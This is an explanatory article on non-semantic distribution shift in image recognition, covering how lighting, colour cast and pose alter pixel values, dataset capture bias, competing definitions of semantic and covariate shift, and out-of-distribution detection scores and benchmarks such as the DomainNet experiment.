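# Non-semantic distribution shift in image recognition: lighting, colour, pose and what test accuracy measures

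## How an image classifier is tested, and what light, colour and pose do to a picture

In image recognition, a non-semantic distribution shift is a change in how pictures look without a change in the categories they show. The pictures still show dogs, cups and trucks, but at dusk, under yellow lamps or from behind. Programs that score well on a standard test often lose accuracy under such a shift. Researchers study this loss partly for practical reasons, since a camera on a car has to work at night. The loss is also evidence about whether the program learned the category itself or how the category usually looks in photographs.

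An image classifier takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a colour image as an array with three dimensions: height, width and colour channel (red, green or blue). In the usual 8-bit format, each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255. A picture 32 pixels on a side is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These are the classifier's only input, with no separate entry for the colour of the lamp or the tilt of the camera.

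The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score per category and answers with the highest-scoring category. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes this as F(x) = argmax_k f_k(x), where x is the picture and f_k(x) is the score for category k. In modern systems the scoring function is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training means running the network on pictures whose correct categories are known and adjusting those numbers so that the correct categories score higher.

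A network can memorise its training pictures, so a good score on them proves little. Developers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training and test the network on those. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the highest-scoring category is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the five highest-scoring ones. Modas points out that people typically assume the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, meaning the same source with the same mix of subjects and circumstances.

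Research in this field often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 randomly selected test pictures per category. ImageNet is much larger. The version that most papers use has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The challenge's organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers often report accuracy on the validation pictures instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, does this for most of its experiments.

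A random split gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of conditions. A condition here is any property of a picture that can vary while the category stays fixed, such as the light, colour cast, pose or camera setting. Suppose that 1,200 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 pictures were night scenes (an invented figure). A random draw of 10,000 test pictures would contain about 200 of them, give or take a couple of dozen, and the rest would go into training, so night scenes would make up about 2% of each set. The same goes for tilted cameras, yellow lamps and conditions that nobody thought to list. Because the two sets don't differ systematically, the test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on further pictures from the same source. For the same reason, the test set will almost never contain a common condition that the training set lacks.

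MNIST is a well-known set of handwritten digits drawn from an earlier collection, in which the training digits came from employees of the American Census Bureau and the test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators thought this split was unsuited to machine-learning experiments, so they mixed the two groups in both the training and test sets. This produced a cleaner benchmark, but it no longer tested whether a program trained only on the employees' handwriting could read the students'.

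ImageNet's split is slightly different. The training pictures come from an existing collection, while Russakovsky and colleagues gathered a separate batch by the same procedure and divided it at random into validation and test sets. The procedure was to query image search engines with each category's name and synonyms, in English and in languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and then to pay online workers to confirm that each picture showed an example of the category. Because both batches came from the same kinds of query and search engine, they should have much the same mix of conditions, though an exact match isn't guaranteed.

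A score on such a split also weights every condition by how common it is. If a classifier is right 95% of the time by day and never at night, and 2% of the test images are night scenes, its accuracy is 0.98 × 95%, or 93.1%. That is less than two points below its daytime accuracy, so a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell that the classifier always fails at night.

### From light to numbers

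In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) treat an image as the product of scene content and illumination. Sensors and eyes detect light reflected from surfaces, so what they register depends on the light source as well as the object.

A light source emits some amount of red, green and blue, and a surface reflects a fraction of each. These fractions, called the surface's reflectance, depend on the material, such as paint or fur, and not on the lamp. The positions of the object and the camera determine which surfaces face the lens and where each one appears in the picture, and therefore the object's outline. In the camera, exposure, the amount of light let in, scales all three colours by the same factor. White balance scales each colour by its own factor to cancel the tint of the lamp.

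Leaving out gloss, shadow and the angle of the light, the number that the camera stores for one colour channel c is

255 × e × w_c × L_c × R_c, rounded, with anything above 255 cut to 255,

where R_c is the reflectance, L_c the light, w_c the white-balance factor and e the exposure. Now take a mustard-coloured surface with reflectance (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) in red, green and blue. White light is (1, 1, 1). Multiplying gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) again, which the camera stores as (204, 153, 51). Under a lamp with half the blue, (1, 1, 0.5), the product is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), and the stored pixel is (204, 153, 26). The surface is the same one, and the last number has halved.

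| Situation | Light | Camera's adjustment | Stored pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| White light | (1, 1, 1) | none | (204, 153, 51) |
| Half the blue | (1, 1, 0.5) | none | (204, 153, 26) |
| Half the blue, corrected | (1, 1, 0.5) | blue × 2 | (204, 153, 51) |
| White light, same correction by mistake | (1, 1, 1) | blue × 2 | (204, 153, 102) |
| White light, underexposed | (1, 1, 1) | all × 0.5 | (102, 77, 26) |
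| White light, overexposed | (1, 1, 1) | all × 2 | (255, 255, 102) |

(Real cameras also apply a curve that brightens dark tones before saving. With a typical curve, the blue value would fall from about 123 to about 90 instead of from 51 to 26. The argument is the same.)

A correct white balance removes the tint in this simplified case, but the camera has to estimate the colour of the lamp, and a wrong estimate adds a tint to a picture that had none. Overexposure is worse because it destroys information. The red and green values were 204 and 153 and are now both 255, so darkening the file afterwards cannot restore the difference between them.

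The pixel in the second row, (204, 153, 26), could also come from a surface with reflectance (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) under white light, so no program could tell from that pixel alone whether the lamp or the paint had changed. The rest of the picture may show which one changed, for instance if it includes a sheet of paper that should be white. A classifier has to learn this kind of inference from its training pictures, but it doesn't need the inference to classify them if the lamps in those pictures hardly vary.

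Turning a mug moves its pixels rather than multiplying their values, and it hides some surfaces and brings others into view. From the side, a mug looks roughly like a rectangle with a loop attached, and from directly above it looks like a circle with a short bar. The two pictures may match at few pixels, and no camera setting turns one into the other. Light and pose also interact, since turning an object changes which of its sides are in shadow.

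### What photographers leave out

Web photographs don't cover all these conditions evenly, because people choose what to photograph and how, so a random split doesn't test them evenly either. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, describe one part of the problem as capture bias, which means that photographers tend to take pictures of a given object in similar ways. The object is almost always in the centre. When they searched Google Images for "mug", nearly all the mugs had their handles on the right.

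The habit of centring objects has even shaped how researchers test classifiers. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that the usual procedure for ImageNet classifiers is to resize each picture and keep only the central part, which takes advantage of where the object tends to be.

People also hold the camera level and photograph things the right way up. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) bases a training method on this habit. It rotates pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a network to identify the rotation, a task that makes sense only because the originals are nearly all upright. On CIFAR-10, a network whose first two blocks were trained this way, with category labels used only for the final part, reached 91.16% accuracy, against 92.80% for the same architecture trained with labels throughout. So a network can learn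 a good deal about what objects look like from the convention of photographing them upright. Training an ordinary classifier on the same photographs does little to prepare it for an upside-down chair.

For light there are counts. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, looked for low-light pictures in three of the most influential datasets. They found about 1.34% in PASCAL VOC, 0.23% in Microsoft COCO and 0.03% in ImageNet. The figures are approximate and depend on where one draws the line between dim and dark, but even a tenfold undercount would leave ImageNet with very few. In the 2012 validation set they counted 38 low-light pictures out of 50,000. A classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. (They counted 255 in the 1.28 million training pictures, a share about four times smaller.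 If the counts are right, ImageNet's two rounds of collecting did not produce quite the same mix.)

Strong colour casts are also likely to be rarer in web photos than orange lamps are in houses. Cameras and phones usually apply white balance before they save the file, and people who notice an orange cast can correct it or delete the picture.

Such habits differ enough between datasets that a classifier can guess a picture's source better than chance. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. When they used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Side views were especially common in one dataset, for example, and racing cars in ImageNet. They also trained car classifiers on each of six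 datasets and tested them on the others. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without, was 53.4% on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5% on the others.

These results are from 2011, with methods that neural networks have since replaced, and the drop has several causes besides camera habits, including disagreement over what counts as a car. Newer methods don't remove the problem by themselves. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), which returns to the same question, observes that modern networks are far better at discovering patterns in data, and that bias is one of those patterns. Testing across datasets can also miss capture bias, which Torralba and Efros caution might be similar from one dataset to another. If everyone on the web photographs mugs from the same side, testing on a second collection of web photographs will not reveal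 that a classifier depends on that viewpoint.

### NORB, a dataset that varied the conditions on purpose

Photographing objects under controlled conditions keeps photographers' habits out of a dataset. *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (LeCun, Huang and Bottou, 2004) describes NORB, an early dataset made this way. The team put 50 toys from five categories (four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars) on a computer-controlled turntable. They painted every toy the same bright green so that a classifier could not use colour or texture to tell them apart. They photographed each toy from 36 directions and 9 camera heights, under 6 combinations of studio lights, with two cameras side by side, for a total of 50 × 36 × 9 × 6 × 2 = 194,400 pictures. Every toy appears equally often under every condition, whereas collections of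 web images are far less balanced.

The experiments used half of the directions and split the data by toy, with five toys of each category for training and the other five for testing. On plain backgrounds, a linear classifier got 30.2% of the test pictures wrong, and a convolutional network, the type that later dominated the field, got 6.6% wrong. For 2004, this was strong evidence that a network could learn to recognise unfamiliar toys by shape across large changes of angle and light.

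Every angle and every lighting setup in the test had also been in the training set. The network had seen trucks from behind with two lamps off, but not these particular trucks. Its 6.6% error rate therefore measures how well it handled new objects under familiar conditions. Testing it under new conditions would require a different split, such as one that holds back one lighting setup or all the views from above. The released files make that possible because *THE NORB DATASET, V1.0* (Huang and LeCun, 2004) lists the toy, camera height, direction and lighting for each picture of an object. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 come with category labels but no such record of the conditions, so anyone who wanted to re-sort them by lighting or camera angle would first have to work those out picture by picture. Most of the accuracy figures that made image classifiers famous come from datasets without such records.

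## What semantic and non-semantic shift mean

Suppose a classifier is trained to label daytime photographs as cars, trucks or buses. A truck at dusk and a bicycle at noon both differ from its training pictures. The classifier can still label the truck correctly, but any label it gives the bicycle will be wrong, because its only options are car, truck and bus.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, build their definitions on this difference. Their subject is out-of-distribution detection, the task of scoring each input so that a system can flag unfamiliar inputs instead of classifying them. The training data are pairs of a picture x and a label y from a distribution p_in(x, y), where y is one of C categories. After deployment, pictures may come from some other distribution, p_out, in one of two ways:

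- Non-semantic shift: the data come from p_out(x, y), which differs from p_in(x, y), but the labels y are still the training labels.
- Semantic shift: the data come from p_out(x, y′), where {y′} ∩ {y} = ∅. In words, none of the new labels is among the training labels.

The paper's examples of non-semantic shift are cartoons and sketches of familiar objects. Changes in light, colour and pose can be described the same way. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(y), how common each category is, and p(x | y), what pictures of that category look like. Replacing photographs of trucks with sketches changes p(x | truck). Photographing the trucks at dusk, under a yellow lamp or from above also changes it, because the pixel values differ.

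The formula for semantic shift doesn't restrict appearance, so both shifts can happen at once, as with a sketch of a bicycle. Hsu and colleagues test the combinations separately using DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same categories in several styles.

The two shifts also call for different behaviour from a system. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues write that under semantic shift the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label", so the best a system can do is decline to answer. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines the detector's task as estimating the probability that the true label is not among the training labels. Under non-semantic shift, one of the training labels is correct, but researchers disagree about whether a system should flag the picture. *COOkeD* (2025) counts such pictures as in-distribution because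 the classifier should be able to handle them, so by its standard a detector that flags the truck at dusk is wrong. Hsu and colleagues want the system to reject such pictures when its confidence is low.

### Attributes that fix the category and attributes that don't

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, start from the properties of the thing in the picture instead of from the labels. In their model, a hidden description z generates both the picture x and a set of attributes, such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak. The category label is a function of the semantic attributes, Y_S. The covariate attributes, Y_C, can vary freely without the label changing. Semantic shift then means

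p_test(Y_S) ≠ p_train(Y_S),

and covariate shift, which is their name for non-semantic shift, means

p_test(Y_C) ≠ p_train(Y_C).

One example is a self-driving car whose perception system learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle has new semantic attributes, so the system should flag it as unknown. Nightfall changes only covariate attributes, so the categories may all be familiar, but engineers should still expect performance to drop.

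Under this version, a property is semantic if changing it alone would change the name of the object, and covariate if it wouldn't. An object with no hollow to hold liquid isn't a mug, so the hollow is a semantic attribute. Lighting, exposure and camera angle are covariate attributes, and so is the colour of the glaze, since a mug can be any colour.

Wang and colleagues expect models to react differently to the two shifts, because training optimises a classifier to distinguish semantic attributes while staying invariant to covariate ones. The claim about invariance holds only for conditions that vary in the training pictures, since training doesn't reward a classifier for ignoring a condition that stays the same. ImageNet has hardly any low-light pictures, so training on it gives a classifier little reward for ignoring darkness.

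The two definitions also disagree about changes in class proportions, which neither seems to have been written to cover. If the training set is half cars and half trucks, and the test set is nine-tenths trucks under the same conditions, the joint distribution has changed but the set of labels has not. Under Hsu and colleagues' formula this is non-semantic shift, although no individual picture looks unusual. Under Wang and colleagues' formula it is semantic shift, because the attributes that make something a truck have become more common, although nothing new has appeared. Both papers' examples make it fairly clear that non-semantic shift is meant to cover new appearances and semantic shift new categories. A change in proportions alone is called label shift. Wang and colleagues write that there is "no uniquely optimal framing" for distribution shift.

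### Covariate shift in the strict sense

Much of the literature uses "covariate shift" for any change of appearance that leaves the categories alone. *COOkeD* lists lighting, style and quality as causes, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night. The term is older than this use and has a narrower meaning. Covariates are what statisticians call the input features, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, and covariate shift in the strict sense makes two claims:

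p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), and p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x).

The mix of inputs changes, but any given input has the same probability of each label as before. According to *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020), this typically happens because the sample is biased, since some kinds of input were harder or more expensive to collect than others.

The strict condition, that the labels attached to each input haven't changed, is useful because it lets a developer correct for the shift by training on the old data and weighting each example by p_test(x)/p_train(x). Suppose night scenes make up 2% of the training pictures and 50% of the pictures after deployment. Each night picture gets a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25, and each day picture a weight of 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51. If the training set has no night pictures, the weight is 0.50/0, and Dive into Deep Learning warns that the method breaks down.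 When p_train(x) = 0, p_train(y | x) is also undefined, so it is meaningless to say that it stayed the same. The strict concept may therefore not help with the standard example of covariate shift, training by day and deploying at night.

A change can also preserve every object's label and still alter p(y | x). For example, a classifier might sort painted cards into mustard, with reflectance (0.8, 0.6, 0.2), and ochre, which reflects half as much blue, at (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). Each card fills the frame, and the camera makes no adjustment.

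| Lamp | Mustard card | Ochre card | p(ochre) for the pixel (204, 153, 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, as in training | (204, 153, 51) | (204, 153, 26) | 1 |
| Half the blue | (204, 153, 26) | (204, 153, 13) | 0 |
| Each lamp half the time | both of the above | both of the above | ½, if the cards are equally common |

The new lamp changes the light but not the paint on the cards, so the shift is non-semantic. Yet the correct label for the same image has changed from ochre to mustard. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), so p(y | x) can change when the lamp changes p(x | y).

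The conflict disappears if something else in the frame, such as a sheet of white paper, reveals the colour of the lamp's light. Dive into Deep Learning states the general point that the strict condition holds when the picture determines the label with certainty. The loose usage therefore does little harm for sharp, well-lit photographs of clearly different objects, but it misleads for dim or tiny pictures and for categories that look alike.

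The formulas depend on whether the picture causes the label or the label causes the picture. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest checking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole might have changed a doctor's diagnosis from that photograph, but not the laboratory result of a biopsy. In NORB, a dataset of toys photographed on a turntable, the label comes from the toy itself, so editing the photograph could not change it. ImageNet's labels depended partly on workers who looked at each picture, so an edit could have changed some of them.

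Strict covariate shift is a natural assumption where the picture causes the label, but not for MNIST's handwritten digits. In the blog post *Dataset Shifts*, mmahsereci points out that volunteers received forms telling them which characters to write, so the label came first. A researcher who rotates or darkens the finished digits changes p(x | y), which is a different kind of shift under the strict definitions. mmahsereci also suspects that most machine-learning papers that claim to address covariate shift are doing something else.

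Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the physical reality that the image records, in their case the patient's anatomy. If a hospital trains a model on older patients and then uses it on younger ones, the anatomy differs. They call this population shift, their counterpart of covariate shift. If the hospital trains the model on images from a high-resolution research scanner and then uses it with an ordinary one, the recording of the anatomy, p(x | Z), differs. They call this acquisition shift. The terminology isn't settled, since *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies acquisition shift as a kind of covariate shift. The distinction between population and acquisition shift also applies to images of trucks. A new lamp or exposure setting changes how the camera records a truck, while a new model year changes the trucks themselves, and both count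 as non-semantic shift.

### Hard cases

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier with two categories, dog and vehicle, that receives a picture of a cat. Cat is not one of the categories, so this is semantic shift. But a rule that separates animals from vehicles fits the training pictures just as well as one that separates dogs from vehicles. If the classifier learned the animal rule and answers "dog", it has applied its rule correctly, and the cat is just an animal of unfamiliar appearance. Yang and colleagues call this a semantically grounded covariate shift. Both rules give the same answers on dogs and vehicles, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which one the classifier learned. Li and colleagues make the related point that a model trained only to distinguish trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

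It is hard to separate semantic from non-semantic shift without ambiguity, because the answer can depend on which categories the classifier has learned. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives a fox shown to a dog-versus-cat classifier as an example of a new category, and most people would agree. But the classifier may have learned to separate canines from felines, in which case the fox, as a canine, belongs to a category it already has.

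Categories with different names can also overlap. Yang and colleagues found that one earlier collection of supposedly new categories included "pastry dough", although the 1,000-category ImageNet already has "dough". Nearly every picture in the category "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet category. Violas and violins are almost impossible to tell apart unless they are side by side. The condition {y′} ∩ {y} = ∅ is easy to check for a list of names, but it is supposed to guarantee that the two sets of pictures show different kinds of things.

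Turning a mug upside down doesn't change what it is, but an upside-down handwritten 6 reads as a 9, so a digit's orientation can vary only a little. A 6 that leans by 20 degrees is still a 6, and it stops being one somewhere before 180 degrees, with no exact cutoff. Whether the label changes also depends on what it records. If it records what a reader would see, turning the 6 upside down changes the label. If it records what the writer meant, the label is still 6 and the shift is non-semantic. Suppose, in this case, that the two digits are equally common, people write them as exact half-turns of each other, and half of the test sheets are upside down. A picture that was certainly a 9 in training is then a 9 with probability one half at test time, as with the painted cards.

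Colour is irrelevant to whether something is a truck, but it is important for telling a lemon from a lime. *LucidPPN* (2024) introduces a classifier that handles colour separately from other visual features. The paper found that colour helped with natural categories such as birds and flowers but not with car models, since one model comes in many colours. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) added artificial colour to greyscale pictures, and a VGG network then recognised some categories much better, including the orange, the goldfinch and the green snake.

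Even so, colour doesn't define a lemon, since unripe lemons are green. Colour is evidence about the category, which fits awkwardly into a scheme where an attribute either determines the label or varies freely. It also matters whether the fruit or the light changes colour. A lime under a yellow lamp is still a lime, so the lamp's colour is a covariate attribute even when the fruit's colour is informative. Shifting every hue in a photograph by the same amount imitates a change of fruit about as well as a change of lamp. The distinction doesn't matter for trucks, because neither new paint nor new lighting changes the label.

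**Pictures too dark to read.** At a hundredth of the original exposure, the mustard surface from the earlier example is stored as (2, 2, 1). So is a pale yellow surface with reflectance (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). At full exposure, the pale yellow would be clearly different, at (204, 204, 102). At a thousandth, every surface is stored as (0, 0, 0). *Feature Dropout* (2022), a study of the image changes that developers apply during training, uses the term "augmentation collision" for pictures from different categories becoming the same black image. With ten equally common categories, the best possible accuracy on black images is 10%, for a person or a network. The truck in the dark is still a truck, so this is a non-semantic shift by the definitions, but we can't learn anything about the classifier from a loss of accuracy on such pictures.

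The usual remedy is to require that people can still recognise the object. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, write this as Ω(x*) = Ω(x), where Ω is the human visual system, x the original picture and x* the altered one. The rule is sensible for building a test, but filtering training pictures for legibility is one reason they are clearer than the pictures a system is later given. Tamang and colleagues mention that someone compiling handwriting data may discard illegible characters, although some characters are more likely than others to be written illegibly. Castro and colleagues observe that discarding noisy or low-contrast scans has much the same effect as changing the scanner.

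### How far is far enough?

The tilted 6 and the dimming lamp raise the question of when a gradual change becomes a shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises the same question about categories. For a model trained on "African elephant", "African bush elephant" is a new category but hardly a different animal. The paper compares the problem to the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. It proposes measuring how far a picture has shifted from the training distribution instead of deciding whether it is out-of-distribution.

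Their benchmark, IS-OOD (for "incremental shift"), does this with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, giving a picture numbers close to those of texts that describe it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Write texts that combine a category name with a phrase for style or image quality. Pair each text with one that changes only the name and one that changes only the phrase.
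2. Find a rotation of CLIP's number lists (an orthogonal matrix) such that the first half of the rotated list responds to the name and the second half to the phrase.
3. Apply the same rotation to pictures, which works to the extent that CLIP treats pictures and texts alike.
4. For each new picture, measure the distance to nearby pictures in the 1,000-category ImageNet, separately for each half.

Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million pictures from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains the 1,000 categories, into eight levels each of semantic and covariate shift. To check the split, they classified ImageNet test pictures by matching them to category names, using the full list and each half alone. Accuracy was 70.1% with the full list, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The separation is good but not clean, because the covariate half still scored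 well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories.

Long and colleagues scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50%. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the smallest and the largest semantic shift and changed much less with covariate shift, as one would hope. In these photographs, a larger covariate shift usually made new categories slightly harder to detect. In a second set, made with an image generator and including extreme styles such as papercut, many detectors instead did better as the style became stranger. Long and colleagues suspect that these detectors were treating the style itself as the novelty.

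The counts in the 64 cells show that the two shifts tend to occur together in the photographs, although Wang and colleagues describe them as independent axes and they are independent as concepts. Of the 43,793 pictures at the highest covariate level, 88% were also at the highest semantic level, compared with 7% of all the pictures, and none were at the lowest semantic level. Unusual subjects may tend to appear in unusual kinds of picture, though some of the overlap could come from the imperfect split. Either way, someone who collects pictures of new categories will probably also collect new conditions unless they take care not to.

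Measuring shift by degree removes the need for a sharp boundary, but researchers still have to decide what counts as semantic. Long and colleagues decided this by putting category names in one part of their texts and style phrases in the other. They also removed from their generated set the styles that seriously distorted the content, again applying the legibility rule. Other papers use two coarse grades. For example, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) distinguishes near from far versions of both shifts.

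### Relative to a label set and a task

The hard cases all show that whether a property of a picture is semantic depends on the chosen list of labels and the question being asked. *Feature Dropout* notes that most object classifiers should ignore brightness, but a classifier that tells the time of day needs it.

A robot experiment shows how overlooking this can harm performance. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes a robot arm with two tasks: putting a red ball into a black bin, where the ball's colour doesn't matter, and picking either a red or a blue ball of identical shape, depending on a verbal instruction. Randomly varying colours over the whole colour wheel during training is a common way to make a model robust to lighting. After such training, the success rate on the red-or-blue task was at most 48.8%, compared with 78.8% for a model trained without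 it. A robot that could pick up balls perfectly but chose between them at random would score about 50%. The training was reasonable for the bin task, where hue was a covariate attribute, but it taught the model to discard hue when hue was the semantic attribute in the other task.

Whether a condition counts as a shift also depends on the training data. Night is a shift for a model trained on daytime pictures, but not for one whose training pictures were half night scenes. Describing a model as "robust to non-semantic shift" is therefore incomplete without stating the labels, the training pictures and the conditions that changed. For everyday labels such as dog, cup and truck, changes in the light, the camera's colour cast and the viewpoint are uncontroversially non-semantic as long as a person can still recognise the object.

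### Conflicting uses of "semantic"

Papers agree more on examples of semantic shift than on its formal definition. Hsu and colleagues define it by disjoint labels, and at least three other conditions are in use. The definitions differ on whether a change in the proportions of familiar categories counts as semantic shift.

| Condition for semantic shift | Where it appears | Does it hold if only the proportions change? |
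|---|---|---|
| No test label is a training label | Hsu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | No |
| P(Y) changes | *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* | Yes |
| P(Y given X) changes | Tamang and colleagues | Only if some pictures are ambiguous |
| P(Y given X) changes and P(X) does not | Wang and colleagues, before they introduce attributes | No, because P(X) normally changes too |

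The last condition is hard to reconcile with the standard example, because adding bicycles to the cars adds pictures of bicycles to the inputs, which changes P(X). *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) states that new labels also alter the distribution of inputs. A condition on P(Y given X) covers not only new categories but also changes in what the old labels mean. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a task that switches from telling cats from dogs to telling white animals from black ones. The pictures stay the same, but nearly all the answers become wrong. The textbook calls this concept shift, and Tamang and colleagues use "concept" and "semantic" shift interchangeably.

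More confusingly, "semantic" sometimes describes what has changed and sometimes what has stayed the same. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make a classifier fail. Hosseini and Poovendran made their "semantic adversarial examples" by shifting the colours of whole pictures, and by definition a human viewer must still see the same object in them. "Semantic" here refers to the meaning that the attack preserves, so these examples are cases of non-semantic shift.

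"Semantic generalisation" means recognising a category despite changes in appearance that do not change what the object is, so testing it requires pictures under non-semantic shift.

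## Benchmarks for new categories, and why detectors react to appearance

An out-of-distribution detector gives each picture a score, and the system withholds its answer when the score falls below a threshold. Many benchmarks measure how well detectors flag pictures from new categories. In several of them, these pictures also look different from the training pictures, and detectors respond strongly to that difference.

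### From category scores to a detection score

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. Softmax turns the classifier's raw category scores f_k into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

The detection score is the largest p_k. Suppose a picture of a truck gets raw scores of 2 for car, 5 for truck and 1 for bus. The exponentials are 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, so the largest probability is 148.4/158.5, or 0.94. For a picture of a bicycle with raw scores of 2, 2.5 and 1.5, the largest probability is only 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, the system labels the truck and flags the bicycle.

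This works only if the classifier spreads its probability across several labels when it gets an unfamiliar picture, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. A bicycle with raw scores of 1, 4 and 0 also gets 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Hsu and colleagues cite an early example in which a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91%.

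Some later detectors use the information that softmax discards. Max-Logit takes the highest raw score, which is 5 for the truck and 4 for this second bicycle. Energy takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which gives 5.07 and 4.07. Others use the network's features, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from the picture. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far these features are from the average of the nearest training category. ViM combines a similar distance with the raw scores, and ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the scores.

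AUROC compares detectors without fixing a threshold. Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. There are nine ways to pair a familiar picture with an unfamiliar one, and the familiar picture scores higher in six of them, so AUROC is 6/9, or about 67%. An AUROC below 50% means the detector ranks most pairs the wrong way round.

A detector with a decent AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar pictures in use. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar pictures, setting each threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures would pass. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures also passed.

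### What a detector is for

Yang and colleagues separate two aims that researchers often run together. New-class detection looks for categories that were absent from training, for instance to collect examples of them for the next round of training. Failure detection looks for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason. Hsu and colleagues' experiments imply a third aim, which is to flag any departure from the training distribution. The aims agree about new categories and disagree about nearly everything else:

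| Picture | New-class detection | Failure detection | Any departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar category, usual appearance, classifier right | accept | accept | accept |
| Familiar category, usual appearance, classifier wrong | accept | flag | accept |
| Familiar category, changed appearance, classifier right | accept | accept | flag |
| Familiar category, changed appearance, classifier wrong | accept | flag | flag |
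| New category | flag | flag | flag |

Many benchmarks contain only ordinary test pictures and pictures of new categories. A detector that responds only to unusual appearance can do well on these benchmarks if the new categories happen to look unusual.

### The DomainNet experiment

In 2020, Hsu and colleagues tested the two shifts using DomainNet, which contains images in several styles. They put 173 of its 345 categories in group A and 172 in group B, then trained a network (a ResNet-34) only on photographs of group A, called real-A. The network was 73.6% accurate on held-out photographs of the same kind. Photographs of group B (real-B) are a semantic shift, sketches of group A (sketch-A) are a non-semantic shift, and sketches of group B (sketch-B) combine the two. They repeated the test with infographics and with "quickdraw", a set of rough line drawings, in place of sketches.

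Their own detector, DeConf-C, starts from the idea that a classifier's confidence silently assumes a familiar picture. By the rules of probability,

p(y | familiar, x) = p(y, familiar | x) / p(familiar | x).

If a strange picture has 0.09 on top and 0.1 underneath, the confidence is 0.9, even though the picture is probably not familiar at all. So the network computes each raw score as a quotient, h_k(x)/g(x), in the hope that h_k will come to behave like the top of the fraction and g like the bottom. The detector then uses the largest h_k. (The paper concedes that the quotient encourages this behaviour without guaranteeing it.)

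These are the AUROC values in percent, with real-A as the familiar set:

| Test pictures | What changed | Maximum softmax probability | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| real-B | categories | 75.1 | 69.8 |
| sketch-A | style | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| sketch-B | both | 81.8 | 89.1 |
| infograph-A | style | 79.6 | 89.0 |
| infograph-B | both | 82.1 | 90.9 |
| quickdraw-A | style | 78.8 | 96.9 |
| quickdraw-B | both | 80.5 | 97.4 |

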